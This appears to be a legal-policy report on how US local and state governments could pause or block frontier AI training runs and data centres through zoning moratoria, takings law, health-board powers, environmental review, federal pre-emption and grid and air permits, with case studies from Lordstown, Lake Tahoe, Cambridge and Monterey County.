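
Developers who go to federal court can fail before a judge reaches any of these points. In October a judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge to a moratorium partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed, Monterose (2026) reported. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer may sue again. In Michigan, a city has argued that a court cannot yet review its one-year pause because the pause is not a final decision on land use, according to Goldberg (2026). If judges accept that argument, a moratorium could expire before a court reviewed it, much as the Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic's models before a court could rule.

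### The Dutch pause of 2022

A developer blocked by a local moratorium can try the next town. In February 2022, the Netherlands removed that option by pausing new very large data centres nationally. Hugo de Jonge, the minister responsible for planning, used a preparatory decision, which freezes development while the authorities write new rules. For nine months, municipalities could not allow new data centres that covered more than ten hectares and drew 70 megawatts or more. The minister exempted Eemshaven and Middenmeer, where such sites already stood.

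The pause followed a national dispute over Meta's plan for a huge data centre at Zeewolde, which the local council had approved two months earlier. The government cited the shortage of land and the demand for renewable electricity, and later made the restrictions permanent with similar exceptions. The government did not need a law on AI to do this, and hardly anyone in the debate was thinking about frontier models. The one-gigawatt site in the standard example would have been about 14 times the power threshold.

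No US federal official has general power over the use of private land, so the federal government could not directly copy a moratorium like Lordstown's, but a state legislature could. In Ohio, a campaign group called Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would prohibit the construction of large data centres. The industry would probably respond by leaving the state. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told WVXU that he hoped Ohio's communities would not "send us to other states".

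### Fear of AI as a reason for zoning

The councils in these disputes were worried about water, noise and electricity bills. It is less clear whether a council could refuse a data centre because it feared the model a company would train there.

The leading zoning case, *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), also came from an Ohio village. The US Supreme Court upheld zoning in general and said that a rule is invalid only if it is clearly arbitrary and has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or general welfare. This test is lenient, and "safety" is a broad term. A council could cite the break-in at Hugging Face, expert warnings and the companies' own pauses, and argue that its residents would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else.

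Zoning protects people by controlling where things are built. Moving a factory away from houses works because noise, smoke and fire hazards diminish with distance. But a model trained in Lordstown is no more dangerous to the village than the same model trained in Texas, so a judge could reasonably ask how the ban makes anyone there safer. The council might reply that lawmakers may deal with part of a problem, and that sites with a gigawatt of power are scarce enough for each refusal to matter. That reply is credible, but it is an argument about national policy, and the council has authority over only a few square miles.

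A company would also cite *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), in which the Supreme Court struck down a city's requirement that a home for people with intellectual disabilities get a special permit. The Court held that neighbours' fears do not justify different treatment unless factors relevant to zoning support them. The case is an imperfect match because the Court suspected prejudice against a group of people, a concern that does not apply to a training cluster. But a developer could use it to ask why a data centre needs stricter rules than a warehouse with the same noise and traffic.

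Local officials mostly avoid the issue by giving physical reasons for their moratoriums. The Village of Ashwaubenon's *Ordinance O6-1-26*, a Wisconsin moratorium on hyperscale data centres, lists electromagnetic fields, air quality, water, electricity demand and fire. In Allen Park, Michigan, residents complained about AI's effect on jobs, but the planning commissioners recommended a moratorium so that the city could write rules on water, noise and the environment, according to Planet Detroit's *Allen Park planners reject data center* (2026). Ypsilanti Township, also in Michigan, opposed a $1.2 billion data centre backed by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The township imposed a six-month moratorium on major electrical infrastructure, which 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* called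 a delaying tactic.

How much a mixed motive matters depends on the kind of decision. When a council passes a general ordinance, courts usually defer to it and often accept thin evidence, according to Legal 500. When a board refuses one applicant, it acts more like a court, and a judge can overturn a decision that rests on speculation or neighbours' complaints. A town-wide moratorium motivated partly by fear of AI is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than a permit refusal with the same motive. Relying on physical objections also has a drawback, because a developer can address them. If the company installs closed-loop cooling and quieter fans, the council may run out of lawful objections while residents remain as afraid of the model as before.

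### A building and the computation inside it

At stage A of the standard example, the outcome depends on how far the company has got with its permits. If it has submitted only a draft plan, a moratorium like Lordstown's can stop the project. If it has filed a complete application, Ohio law probably applies the rules in force on the day it filed. Starting construction would strengthen its position, since Lordstown's ban exempted data centres already being built. WVXU expected Ohio's permitted projects to go ahead largely as planned despite the November votes. Local officials would have a better chance of stopping later phases of the campus that need their own permits.

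A year's pause is more than three times as long as the standard 100-day training run. But it applies to one place, and a company that has not yet installed its chips can send them elsewhere. A size limit could be more effective than a delay if many towns adopted it. A 25-megawatt data centre, the largest Trenton now allows, would need about 11 years to use as much electricity as the standard run.

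At stage B, on day 30 of the run, zoning provides very little authority to halt training. The company has its permits and a finished building, which would give it a vested right under any of the rules Vorys describes. If the council then changed the code, the data centre would become a nonconforming use, which the owner may normally continue because it was lawful when it began. Some states let cities phase out such uses, but this takes years.

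Zoning can apply to an existing building when its use changes. In Amherst, Ohio, a developer wanted to turn three industrial buildings into a data centre, and the zoning board refused because the city's industrial code did not list data centres as a permitted use, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Amherst zoning board rejects variance for data center project*. A company that switches a data centre from serving customers to training a model has not changed the building's use in this sense, because it is still a data centre.

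The council can enforce the conditions of the permit, such as limits on noise or on testing diesel generators, and ask a court for an injunction if the company breaks them. The company would respond by quietening the fans and continuing the training run. Officials would have to bargain for control of the computation at stage A, for example by offering a tax abatement to a company that promised not to train models above a certain size. The village of Perry, Ohio, already ties abatements to limits on size, noise and environmental impact. A promise about training would be much harder to enforce, because a zoning inspector can measure noise at the fence but would need the company's records to learn what its chips were computing.

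## The Lake Tahoe moratorium and compensation for a pause

A public authority with the power to stop a data centre may still have to pay compensation for using that power. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and this rule also binds states and local councils. The leading case on temporary stops comes from Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where a regional agency banned almost all building on sensitive land for 32 months.

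### Thirty-two months without building

Lake Tahoe is exceptionally clear because few algae grow in it. As builders covered the surrounding slopes with asphalt and concrete, rain washed more nutrients into the water and the algae spread. A district judge found that the lake would turn green if this continued and might then need 700 years to recover.

In 1980 California and Nevada, with the approval of Congress, told the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency to write a stricter plan for the area. The agency realised it would miss its deadlines, so it froze building from August 1981 to April 1984 while it wrote the plan. An association of some 2,000 owners sued, along with about 400 owners of vacant lots, most of whom had bought their land to build a home.

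The district judge found that the freeze had temporarily deprived the owners of all economically viable use of their land and held that this was a taking. An appeals court reversed. By then the owners had stopped arguing that their particular circumstances entitled them to compensation and relied entirely on a general rule that any ban on all viable use, however short, is a taking for as long as it lasts. The Supreme Court rejected that rule 6–3 in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

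Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, thought the owners had defined their property circularly. They treated the 32 months of the ban as a separate piece of property, then complained that the government had taken all of it. By that reasoning, every delay in issuing a building permit would be a total taking. Stevens held that a court must consider the parcel as a whole, including the years after the ban, and that land regains its value when a ban ends. The lots had kept some value even during the ban, when the US Forest Service bought more than 400 of them.

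Stevens also worried that if every pause cost money, officials would rush their plans or stop using pauses, and owners would hurry to build before new rules arrived. He wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but he refused to make a year the limit and left that decision to state legislatures. Some had already set limits, from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan.

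Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He counted the freeze as almost six years, because a judge had blocked the agency's 1984 plan and the owners still could not build until 1987. He argued that the government would have had to pay rent to lease the land for that time, and that the owners were no better off under a ban than under a lease. This is a strong fairness argument, and the majority answered it mainly by insisting that regulation and physical appropriation are legally different.

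### The tests for a taking

A court first asks whether the government has physically appropriated property. If the government seizes, occupies or uses property, it must pay, however small the part or short the time. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1982 to a cable-television box on the roof of an apartment building. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it applied the rule to raisins that growers had to hand over, so movable goods such as computer chips are also covered.

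If the government has only restricted how property is used, the court asks whether the owner has lost all of its value. This test comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before a new state law prevented him from building houses on them. The trial court found the lots worthless and ordered the state to pay over $1.2 million. The Supreme Court held that a rule leaving land with no economically beneficial use is normally a taking, whatever its purpose. The owner must lose all of the value, or very nearly all, and a 95 per cent loss does not qualify. The rule is also about land, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Lucas* that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

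Most disputes therefore depend on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Court considered three factors:

- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the rule interfered with reasonable expectations on which the owner had invested;
- the character of the government's action, including whether it resembled a physical invasion or a general adjustment of benefits and burdens.

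The Court found no taking, partly because the owner could keep running the station and earn a reasonable return. The Tahoe owners had also lost under this test in the district court. The judge noted that people in the area waited 25 years on average to build after buying a lot, and that almost everyone had known a crackdown was coming.

### Uses that were already a nuisance

Under *Lucas*, a state need not pay an owner for banning a use that its property and nuisance law already prohibited, even if the ban leaves the property worthless. Nuisance law lets neighbours or officials act against a use of land that seriously harms other people. Scalia gave the example of an owner who must remove a nuclear power station after learning that it sits on an earthquake fault.

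A government that closed a dangerous training run would cite that example, but it would have to show that existing principles of state law made the run unlawful. A new declaration by the legislature would not be enough. Scalia added that a use is probably lawful if similar owners have long engaged in it, and AI companies have trained large models openly for years. The government would have a much better case if the run had already caused damage, such as by attacking other people's computers, than if it relied on a forecast. If the only nuisance were generator noise, the exception would cover an order to reduce it but probably not one to close the whole site.

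### The claim against Hill County

RCM Hill's $100 million suit, which led Hill County, Texas, to repeal its moratorium, included a claim for compensation. The company had spent nearly $1 million over 16 months planning a 1,235-megawatt site, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026), and had contracts to buy the land for more than $80 million. RCM Hill claimed an automatic taking and, in the alternative, a taking under *Penn Central*, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026).

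The automatic claim looked weak after *Tahoe-Sierra* because the ban was to last a year and applied only to certain kinds of development. RCM Hill had a better argument about its contracts, because a right to buy land, unlike the land itself, can expire during a pause. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported the company's claim that the moratorium also threatened its ability to qualify for a grid connection. A developer might not recover a lost contract or connection when the pause ends. However, RCM Hill had spent under $1 million, so its $100 million claim would have depended mostly on the project's possible future value.

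The county could still be liable after repealing the moratorium. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a government must pay for the time a taking was in effect, even if it later withdraws the rule. The repeal shortened that time from a year to a few weeks.

The two sides had settled by mid-July, so no judge ruled on compensation. Shane Brassell, the county's chief elected official, said the lawsuit "still feels like a loss in many ways", according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*.

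A developer that has started building has a stronger claim. According to Legal 500, courts in some states reject a takings claim from a company that has only land and a permit, but will consider one after physical work begins. Prologis, which is building a data centre of nearly a million square feet in Trenton, Ohio, may test this. It sued on 12 November, nine days after voters there approved the 25-megawatt limit. Prologis had already spent over $42 million and held city permits, according to WVXU's *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (2026). Trenton cannot defend its ban as a temporary pause, but it can still answer a *Lucas* claim by pointing out that the land has other uses, such as a smaller data centre.

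State law can be more generous to owners than the Constitution. Arizona's Proposition 207, approved by voters in 2006, requires compensation when a new land-use law reduces the value of property, with an exception for rules that protect public health. The owner of an industrial site in Phoenix is using the proposition to claim more than $54 million over the city's 2025 requirement for special permits, according to KJZZ's *Court* (2026). The judge scheduled a hearing for 17 November, at which Phoenix would have to prove that its ordinance was necessary for public health. If a city restricted a data centre because it feared the AI model being trained there, it would presumably have to prove the danger without the deference that courts usually give councils.

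### Six months at a one-gigawatt site

The research group Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Foxconn's chairman put the cost at up to $47 billion per gigawatt for sites with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

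The table assumes that the site in the standard example costs $44 billion, capital costs the company 8 per cent a year, and an authority stops the project for six months. It also assumes that chips lose value evenly over their working lives, and it uses the money already spent as a rough measure of the property's value.

| State of the project | Money spent | Cost of capital | Lost chip value | Share of value lost |
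|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-finished building, no chips | $7 billion | $0.28 billion | None | 4% |
| Finished site, chips last five years | $44 billion | $1.76 billion | $3 billion | 11% |
| Finished site, chips last three years | $44 billion | $1.76 billion | $5 billion | 15% |

The loss on a finished site with chips that last five years is about $26 million a day, close to the earlier estimate of $27 million, which assumed a higher purchase price. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $4.25 billion for six months. An idle site would cost somewhat less because it would use less electricity.

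In all three cases the authority leaves the property with the company, so there is no physical appropriation. The company also keeps at least 85 per cent of the value, so *Lucas* does not apply. That leaves the *Penn Central* test, under which the economic impact looks small compared with earlier cases. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owner of a Los Angeles brickyard although a city ban had reduced the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. In 1926 the Court upheld the Village of Euclid's zoning, which had allegedly reduced the value of the landowner's property by about three-quarters.

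The other two factors favor the company more. At stage B it has permits and a finished site, so its expectations are much firmer than those of a developer with a draft plan. An order against one company also singles it out, which Stevens thought a general moratorium was less likely to do. But the government could reply that it was preventing harm, and that a company that had paused its own training for safety reasons knew the risks. The government would probably win if it imposed a single six-month stop, but its case would be weaker if it kept renewing the order.

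An order that stopped only training would be easier still to defend, because the company could use the chips to serve paying customers.

Even with a strong takings claim, a company would not be able to resume training on that basis. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges should not block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. A company stopped on day 30 would need another argument to resume, such as that the official lacked authority to stop it.

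### Chips that lose value during a pause

Stevens's assumption that property recovers when a ban ends is reasonable for land but much less so for chips, which can become obsolete even while unused. Six idle months use up a tenth of a processor's working life if that life is five years, or a sixth if it is three. A pause as long as Tahoe's would use up more than half of the five-year life and almost nine-tenths of the three-year one. The company could fairly argue that a temporary order had permanently destroyed part of its property.

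The parcel-as-a-whole rule limits this argument. If a judge counted the land, building and chips together, the company would still have $14 billion of its $44 billion investment after every chip became worthless. If the judge counted the chips separately, the government could cite Scalia's remark about personal property and *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Court found no taking in a ban on selling eagle feathers, although the ban removed their most profitable use. The rapid ageing of chips therefore matters mainly as evidence of economic impact under *Penn Central*. It makes a long stop considerably more likely to require compensation, but it doesn't make every pause a taking.

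### Seizure and condemnation

If the government took over the cluster for its own work, it would owe compensation from the first day. Courts usually measure this by market rent, which would probably exceed $4 billion for six months, since the owner's costs over that period are about that much. If the government instead ordered the company to leave the chips idle, the company could lose a similar amount and receive nothing, as the owners of the closed gold mines did. An order to switch the cluster from training to government software repairs might therefore cost the public far more than an order to stop.

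The government can also use eminent domain, its power to buy property without the owner's consent. A legislature must authorise the purchase, the purchase must be for a public use, and the government must pay market value. The Supreme Court interpreted "public use" broadly in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). The government would not have to prove that the model was a nuisance. Where Congress has authorised the purchase and provided the money, a 1931 law lets federal officials take ownership immediately by depositing the estimated price with a court.

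At stage A this could be fairly cheap. The $80 million that RCM Hill agreed to pay for its land is about 0.2 per cent of the cost of a finished gigawatt. At stage B officials could condemn a lease for the remaining 70 days instead of buying the site, but that would still cost at least $1.6 billion at Epoch's rate.

Even if officials bought or leased the site, the company could resume training elsewhere from its checkpoint, so officials might also try to condemn the weights. In the 1980s, Oakland tried to condemn the Raiders football team to keep it from moving to Los Angeles. California's highest court accepted that a city could in principle condemn intangible property, but a lower appeals court later blocked the attempt because it would interfere with interstate commerce. That limit applies to states and cities but not to Congress, which could authorise federal officials to buy the weights.

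## Local bans on hazardous research in Cambridge and Monterey County

The Lordstown and Lake Tahoe moratoria stopped owners from building on their land. A few local governments have stopped particular kinds of research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused genetic engineering in 1976 and banned work on nerve gas in 1984. Monterey County, California, blocked an outdoor test of altered bacteria in 1986. These bans resemble an order against a training run more than zoning decisions do, because the officials objected to the work itself.

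### Genetic engineering in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by inserting DNA from one organism into another's. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 they called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, issued guidelines that assigned each type of experiment a level of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4.

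The Cambridge city council held a hearing the same day on Harvard's plan for a high-containment laboratory in the city. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The phrase "good faith" suggests that the council was relying more on Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to cooperate than on any power to punish them. The council later extended the moratorium, by three months according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* or by four according to the same newspaper's *Red Tape and DNA*.

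Nobody had been hurt by these experiments, and the Cambridge council's only evidence of danger was the NIH's classification of them as riskier and conflicting testimony from scientists. The council therefore appointed a review board of residents, including a doctor, a nurse and a former councillor. In an August 1976 letter, the city asked the board to consider whether P3 research might have "any adverse effect on public health".

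The board recommended letting the work continue under stricter rules than the NIH's. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the council adopted them unanimously in February 1977, with Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voting in favour. The ordinance required laboratories to write a safety manual, train their staff and submit to a city biohazards committee, which still exists under another name.

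Most of the researchers waited, but Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy, according to Gizmodo. Cambridge Day (2026) credits the episode with leading to the city's later biotechnology boom. That is plausible, since companies knew what rules they would face, but the effect is hard to separate from that of having Harvard and MIT nearby.

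The pause lasted about seven months and came before Harvard had its new laboratory, so it corresponds to stage A of the standard example. Harvard also had to keep dealing with the city council, so it had reason to comply. An AI company on day 30 of a training run would have much less reason to honour a request to pause in good faith.

### Nerve gas at Arthur D. Little

Eight years later Cambridge used a binding power. Massachusetts law lets local health boards make "reasonable health regulations" and prohibit any trade that may become a nuisance or harm the inhabitants. The legislature had given these powers in Cambridge to one official, the commissioner of health and hospitals.

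Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, had contracts with the Defense Department to test small quantities of chemical weapons. It began the work in autumn 1983 in a new $1 million laboratory that met all federal and state standards but stood within several hundred feet of a residential neighbourhood. On 13 March 1984 the commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, banned anyone from testing, storing, transporting or disposing of five agents in the city, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. He did so without a hearing or a finished study of the risk. The ban was to last until two groups of experts had reported and he had reviewed their findings.

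The firm sued within days, and a judge suspended the ban. In September a scientific committee concluded that an accidental release was "unlikely but not impossible" and that members of the public might be within range of a lethal dose. Chalfen then reissued the ban. A trial judge upheld it in February 1985, but about two weeks later an appeals judge let the testing resume because he saw "no real risk", according to Winslow's *Court Allows Local Laboratory To Resume Nerve Gas Testing*.

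On 1 August, the state's highest court upheld the ban in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985). The firm argued that it deserved a hearing because Chalfen had in effect passed judgment on a single company. Chief Justice Edward Hennessey replied that a citywide rule is still general when it affects only one company, so Chalfen did not have to hold a hearing or make findings. The firm had to show that the ban had no conceivable ground. If the need for it was "fairly debatable", the judges would not substitute their own view. The firm had also promised to keep only limited quantities on site, but Hennessey thought this irrelevant because another laboratory might not do the same.

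Justice Neil Lynch dissented. He pointed out that Chalfen had banned the work before commissioning the studies, that the studies had ignored the firm's promised limits, and that neither gave more than a very vague estimate of the probability of an accident. He wrote that almost anything could be called "not impossible". Lynch would have required substantial evidence, meaning enough to persuade a reasonable person.

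His criticism of the evidence is persuasive, but the majority's rule is still the precedent that a health board in Massachusetts would cite.

The firm stopped testing after the ruling and had removed the chemicals from Cambridge by November, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Yes to Question 1* (1985), an opinion article. But it had been free to test for all but a few weeks of the 16 months between the first ban and the final judgment. If a judge suspended a ban on AI training for that long, the company in the standard example would have several times the 70 days it needs to finish training.

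### Altered bacteria in Monterey County

Some natural bacteria on plants help ice form, which damages crops on cold nights. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, deleted the genetic material responsible and wanted to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on strawberries. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved small field tests in November 1985. Critics worried that nothing could stop the new trait from spreading to other bacteria and affecting other plants. EPA officials replied that extensive data showed no such hazard.

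The company chose a strawberry patch in Monterey County without consulting local officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. Residents complained, and in February 1986 the county supervisors voted unanimously to ban the test for 45 days. State regulators immediately threatened to sue the county for exceeding its authority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Monterey County Supervisors Ban Altered Bacterium*. The supervisors used an interim ordinance, which took effect without the long procedure for an ordinary zoning change. California's planning law lets counties adopt these ordinances to stop a land use while they study permanent rules.

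In March the board voted four to none to extend the ban to 12 May, on the advice of the county's environmental health officer. The board's chairman, Sam Karas, said he would not decide until he had the facts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Test of Altered Bacteria Delayed Further*. The supervisors acted because they lacked evidence, whereas Chalfen could eventually cite a committee's finding that the risk was unacceptable.

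While the county ban was in force, a federal judge upheld the company's EPA permit. The permit met the requirements of federal pesticide law, but it did not oblige the county to make a field available. The EPA then suspended the permit and fined the company after learning that it had injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland building without approval.

Advanced Genetic Sciences looked for sites in other counties and ran the test near Brentwood, in Contra Costa County, in April 1987. No problems had appeared by the end of the test, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future*. Monterey's 90-day ban contributed to a delay of more than a year, but it did not stop the company from running the test elsewhere. An AI company could similarly resume training from a checkpoint at another site.

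### Environmental review of the Berkeley test

Federal law was the obstacle to a similar test that two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had planned earlier. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it, and to write a full environmental impact statement if those effects may be significant. A judge can stop a project until the agency has done this work, but the Act does not forbid harmful projects.

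Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos needed NIH approval for their test because their university received NIH money for recombinant-DNA research. The NIH's advisory committee first voted 7–5 in their favor, with two abstentions. After they cut the number of test sites from six to one, it voted 19–0 in favor, and the NIH director approved the test in June 1983. Jeremy Rifkin, a prominent critic of biotechnology, sued with his Foundation on Economic Trends and other groups. In May 1984, about a week before the planned start, a district judge blocked the test and barred the NIH from approving any others like it.

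The appeals court largely agreed in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985). The plaintiffs had to show that the NIH had neglected a serious question, not that the bacteria were dangerous. The committee's minutes contained a single sentence on the bacteria's possible spread, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. The court kept the order against the Berkeley test but let the NIH consider other experiments one at a time.

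The university argued that a judge could not stop it under NEPA because the Act binds only federal agencies. The court answered that a judge could stop the university too, because the test could not lawfully go ahead without valid federal approval. But the district judge had refused to block NIH reviews of experiments that private companies submitted voluntarily, because he doubted he had jurisdiction over them.

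Lindow spent two years on further research and review. In 1986 the EPA approved a test at Tulelake, near the Oregon border. Rifkin's group and local residents sued again, and the scientists did not plant their potatoes until April 1987. The lawsuits delayed the Berkeley test for almost three years, while Monterey County's ban lasted about 90 days.

A training run on private land with private money needs no federal approval, so NEPA would not apply to the standard example. It could apply to a data centre that leased federal land, took a federal loan or needed a federal wetlands permit. Opponents would still have a harder time than Rifkin did, because Congress excluded projects with minimal federal funding or involvement from NEPA in 2023, and the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer to agencies about how much to study.

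Opponents would also need to show a physical effect on the environment. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency did not have to study the psychological harm residents might suffer from fear of another accident at Three Mile Island. A review of a data centre would therefore focus on its effects on water, air and electricity. Several states have their own versions of NEPA, and California's applies when a city or county uses its discretion to approve a project. Such a review could delay a site at stage A, but it gives nobody grounds to stop a training run on day 30 if the company needs no further permit.

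### When federal law displaces a local ban

Arthur D. Little also argued that federal law overrode the Cambridge ban because the Pentagon had ordered the research. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found no act of Congress that clearly conflicted with the ban, and it refused to treat a defence contract as a federal statute. The Pentagon could have the work done elsewhere, including on its own bases. The firm warned that other cities might copy Cambridge until nobody could do the research, but the court thought this too hypothetical because only one other city had considered a ban.

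That warning would be more persuasive today because data-centre moratoria have spread so quickly. An AI company with a Pentagon contract could also more easily show that stopping its training run would damage national defence if few other sites could host the run. The company would still need a federal law that conflicted with the ban.

Congress has passed such a law for nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Act, which gives a federal agency complete control of radiation safety but leaves states to decide whether they need a plant and can afford it. Two utilities sued under the Act after California, in 1976, stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had accepted a method for permanently disposing of their waste.

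The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983), upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because its purpose was economic. If utilities ran out of space for their waste, they might have to shut down plants that customers had already paid for. A state assembly committee's report had described the problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Justice Byron White wrote that the same moratorium would have been void if California had adopted it for safety reasons.

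The distinction is awkward because many supporters of the moratorium were plainly afraid of radiation. White accepted the state's explanation and declined to search for its true motive. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, agreed with the result but criticised the Court for giving so little guidance on pre-emption. The practical lesson for officials is to write down an economic reason before they vote.

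White also distinguished between refusing new nuclear plants and regulating a plant's construction or operation, which a state could not do even for economic reasons. If Congress gave a federal agency the same exclusive control over AI training, a state might still refuse a new data centre because of its effect on electricity bills, but it could not order the company to stop training on day 30.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

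Congress has not passed anything like the Atomic Energy Act for AI, but the Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

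None of this pre-empts a local ban. Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and agency regulations authorised by Congress override state law, but a President's preference does not. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, makes this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is an advocate, but the Massachusetts court took much the same view in 1985, saying that a vague federal policy cannot displace a state law.

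Before the Commission proposed its statement, Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker version based on notices to consumers. It did so in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the original law but before a judge ruled. So a lawsuit can be effective even if its legal theory is doubtful. On 13 October the Attorney General set up a Justice Department Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the AI task force's open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

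A new act of Congress would matter far more. A bipartisan draft released in June would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A city's ban on large training runs would fit that description.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced afterwards, is narrower. It would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would leave generally applicable laws alone. A ban on training arguably falls into none of these three areas. In November, Trahan proposed going further by preserving any state law that protected people better than the federal one. In September, 26 state attorneys general had asked Congress not to pre-empt state AI laws at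 all, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

### A health board's ban on large training runs

Suppose a city health commissioner in Massachusetts prohibits anyone in the city from training an AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations until a scientific committee has reported. The rule would be specific to AI, but the commissioner would issue it under an ordinary health statute, as Chalfen did.

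The commissioner's power is broad enough that using it to stop a training run is a serious possibility. Massachusetts judges had upheld a health regulation against painting trucks within a city, and a commercial training run is also a trade. It would be harder to show that the run may harm the city's inhabitants. Moving nerve gas out of Cambridge made residents safer, but the danger from a model does not depend on how far away it is. As with zoning, the commissioner would have to argue that preventing one run reduces the danger to everyone, including residents.

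If a court accepted that argument, the commissioner would need little evidence. Under the *Arthur D. Little* test, a credible expert report that serious harm was unlikely but possible would probably be enough. The company's own documents could also serve as evidence. In 1985 the judges noted that Arthur D. Little's director of health and safety shared the experts' view of the risk, and AI developers publish assessments of what their models could do if misused. The commissioner could also cite the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's later pauses in training, whereas the Cambridge court had only the possibility of a leak to consider.

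A judge who preferred Lynch's test would also require the commissioner to give some estimate of how likely the harm was, and evidence connecting it with training rather than with the later use of the model. The commissioner would have to defend the threshold too, because the number of operations is a rough guide to a model's abilities, and better methods let developers get the same result from a smaller run. A company that had isolated its cluster from the internet would expect the commissioner to take that into account, which the majority in 1985 would not have required.

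An Ohio health board that banned AI training would probably lose in court, whatever the evidence of harm. In *D.A.B.E., Inc. v. Toledo-Lucas County Board of Health* (2002), the state's Supreme Court struck down a local board's ban on smoking in public places because the legislature had not given health boards such a broad power to make rules. The evidence that tobacco smoke harms people did not save the ban, and it was far stronger than any evidence about AI training. An Ohio city council could instead try to ban AI training under its constitutional powers of self-government.

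Even in Massachusetts, time and money favour the company. The commissioner could issue a ban on day 30 without a hearing, but the company could ask a judge to suspend it that week. The company would cite the daily cost of an idle cluster, and the city would have to explain why the ban could not wait for a full trial when experts call the harm unlikely. State law also provides for damages if a court overturns a health order made under the regulation, so a 70-day stop could expose the city to a claim of about $1.9 billion.

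## Grid connections and air permits in Texas, Ireland and Mississippi

A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. To get that much power, a company needs either a connection agreement with the public grid or its own generators, which usually burn gas and need an air permit. Officials who control either approval can hold up a site because of its electricity demand or its exhaust. They don't have to show that the AI model is dangerous, whereas a Massachusetts health commissioner would. For eight weeks in the autumn of 2026, Texas blocked both routes for new data centres.

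### The Texas audit

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the state's main grid, to audit the data centres seeking a connection. The same day, ERCOT suspended Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new customers, and stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

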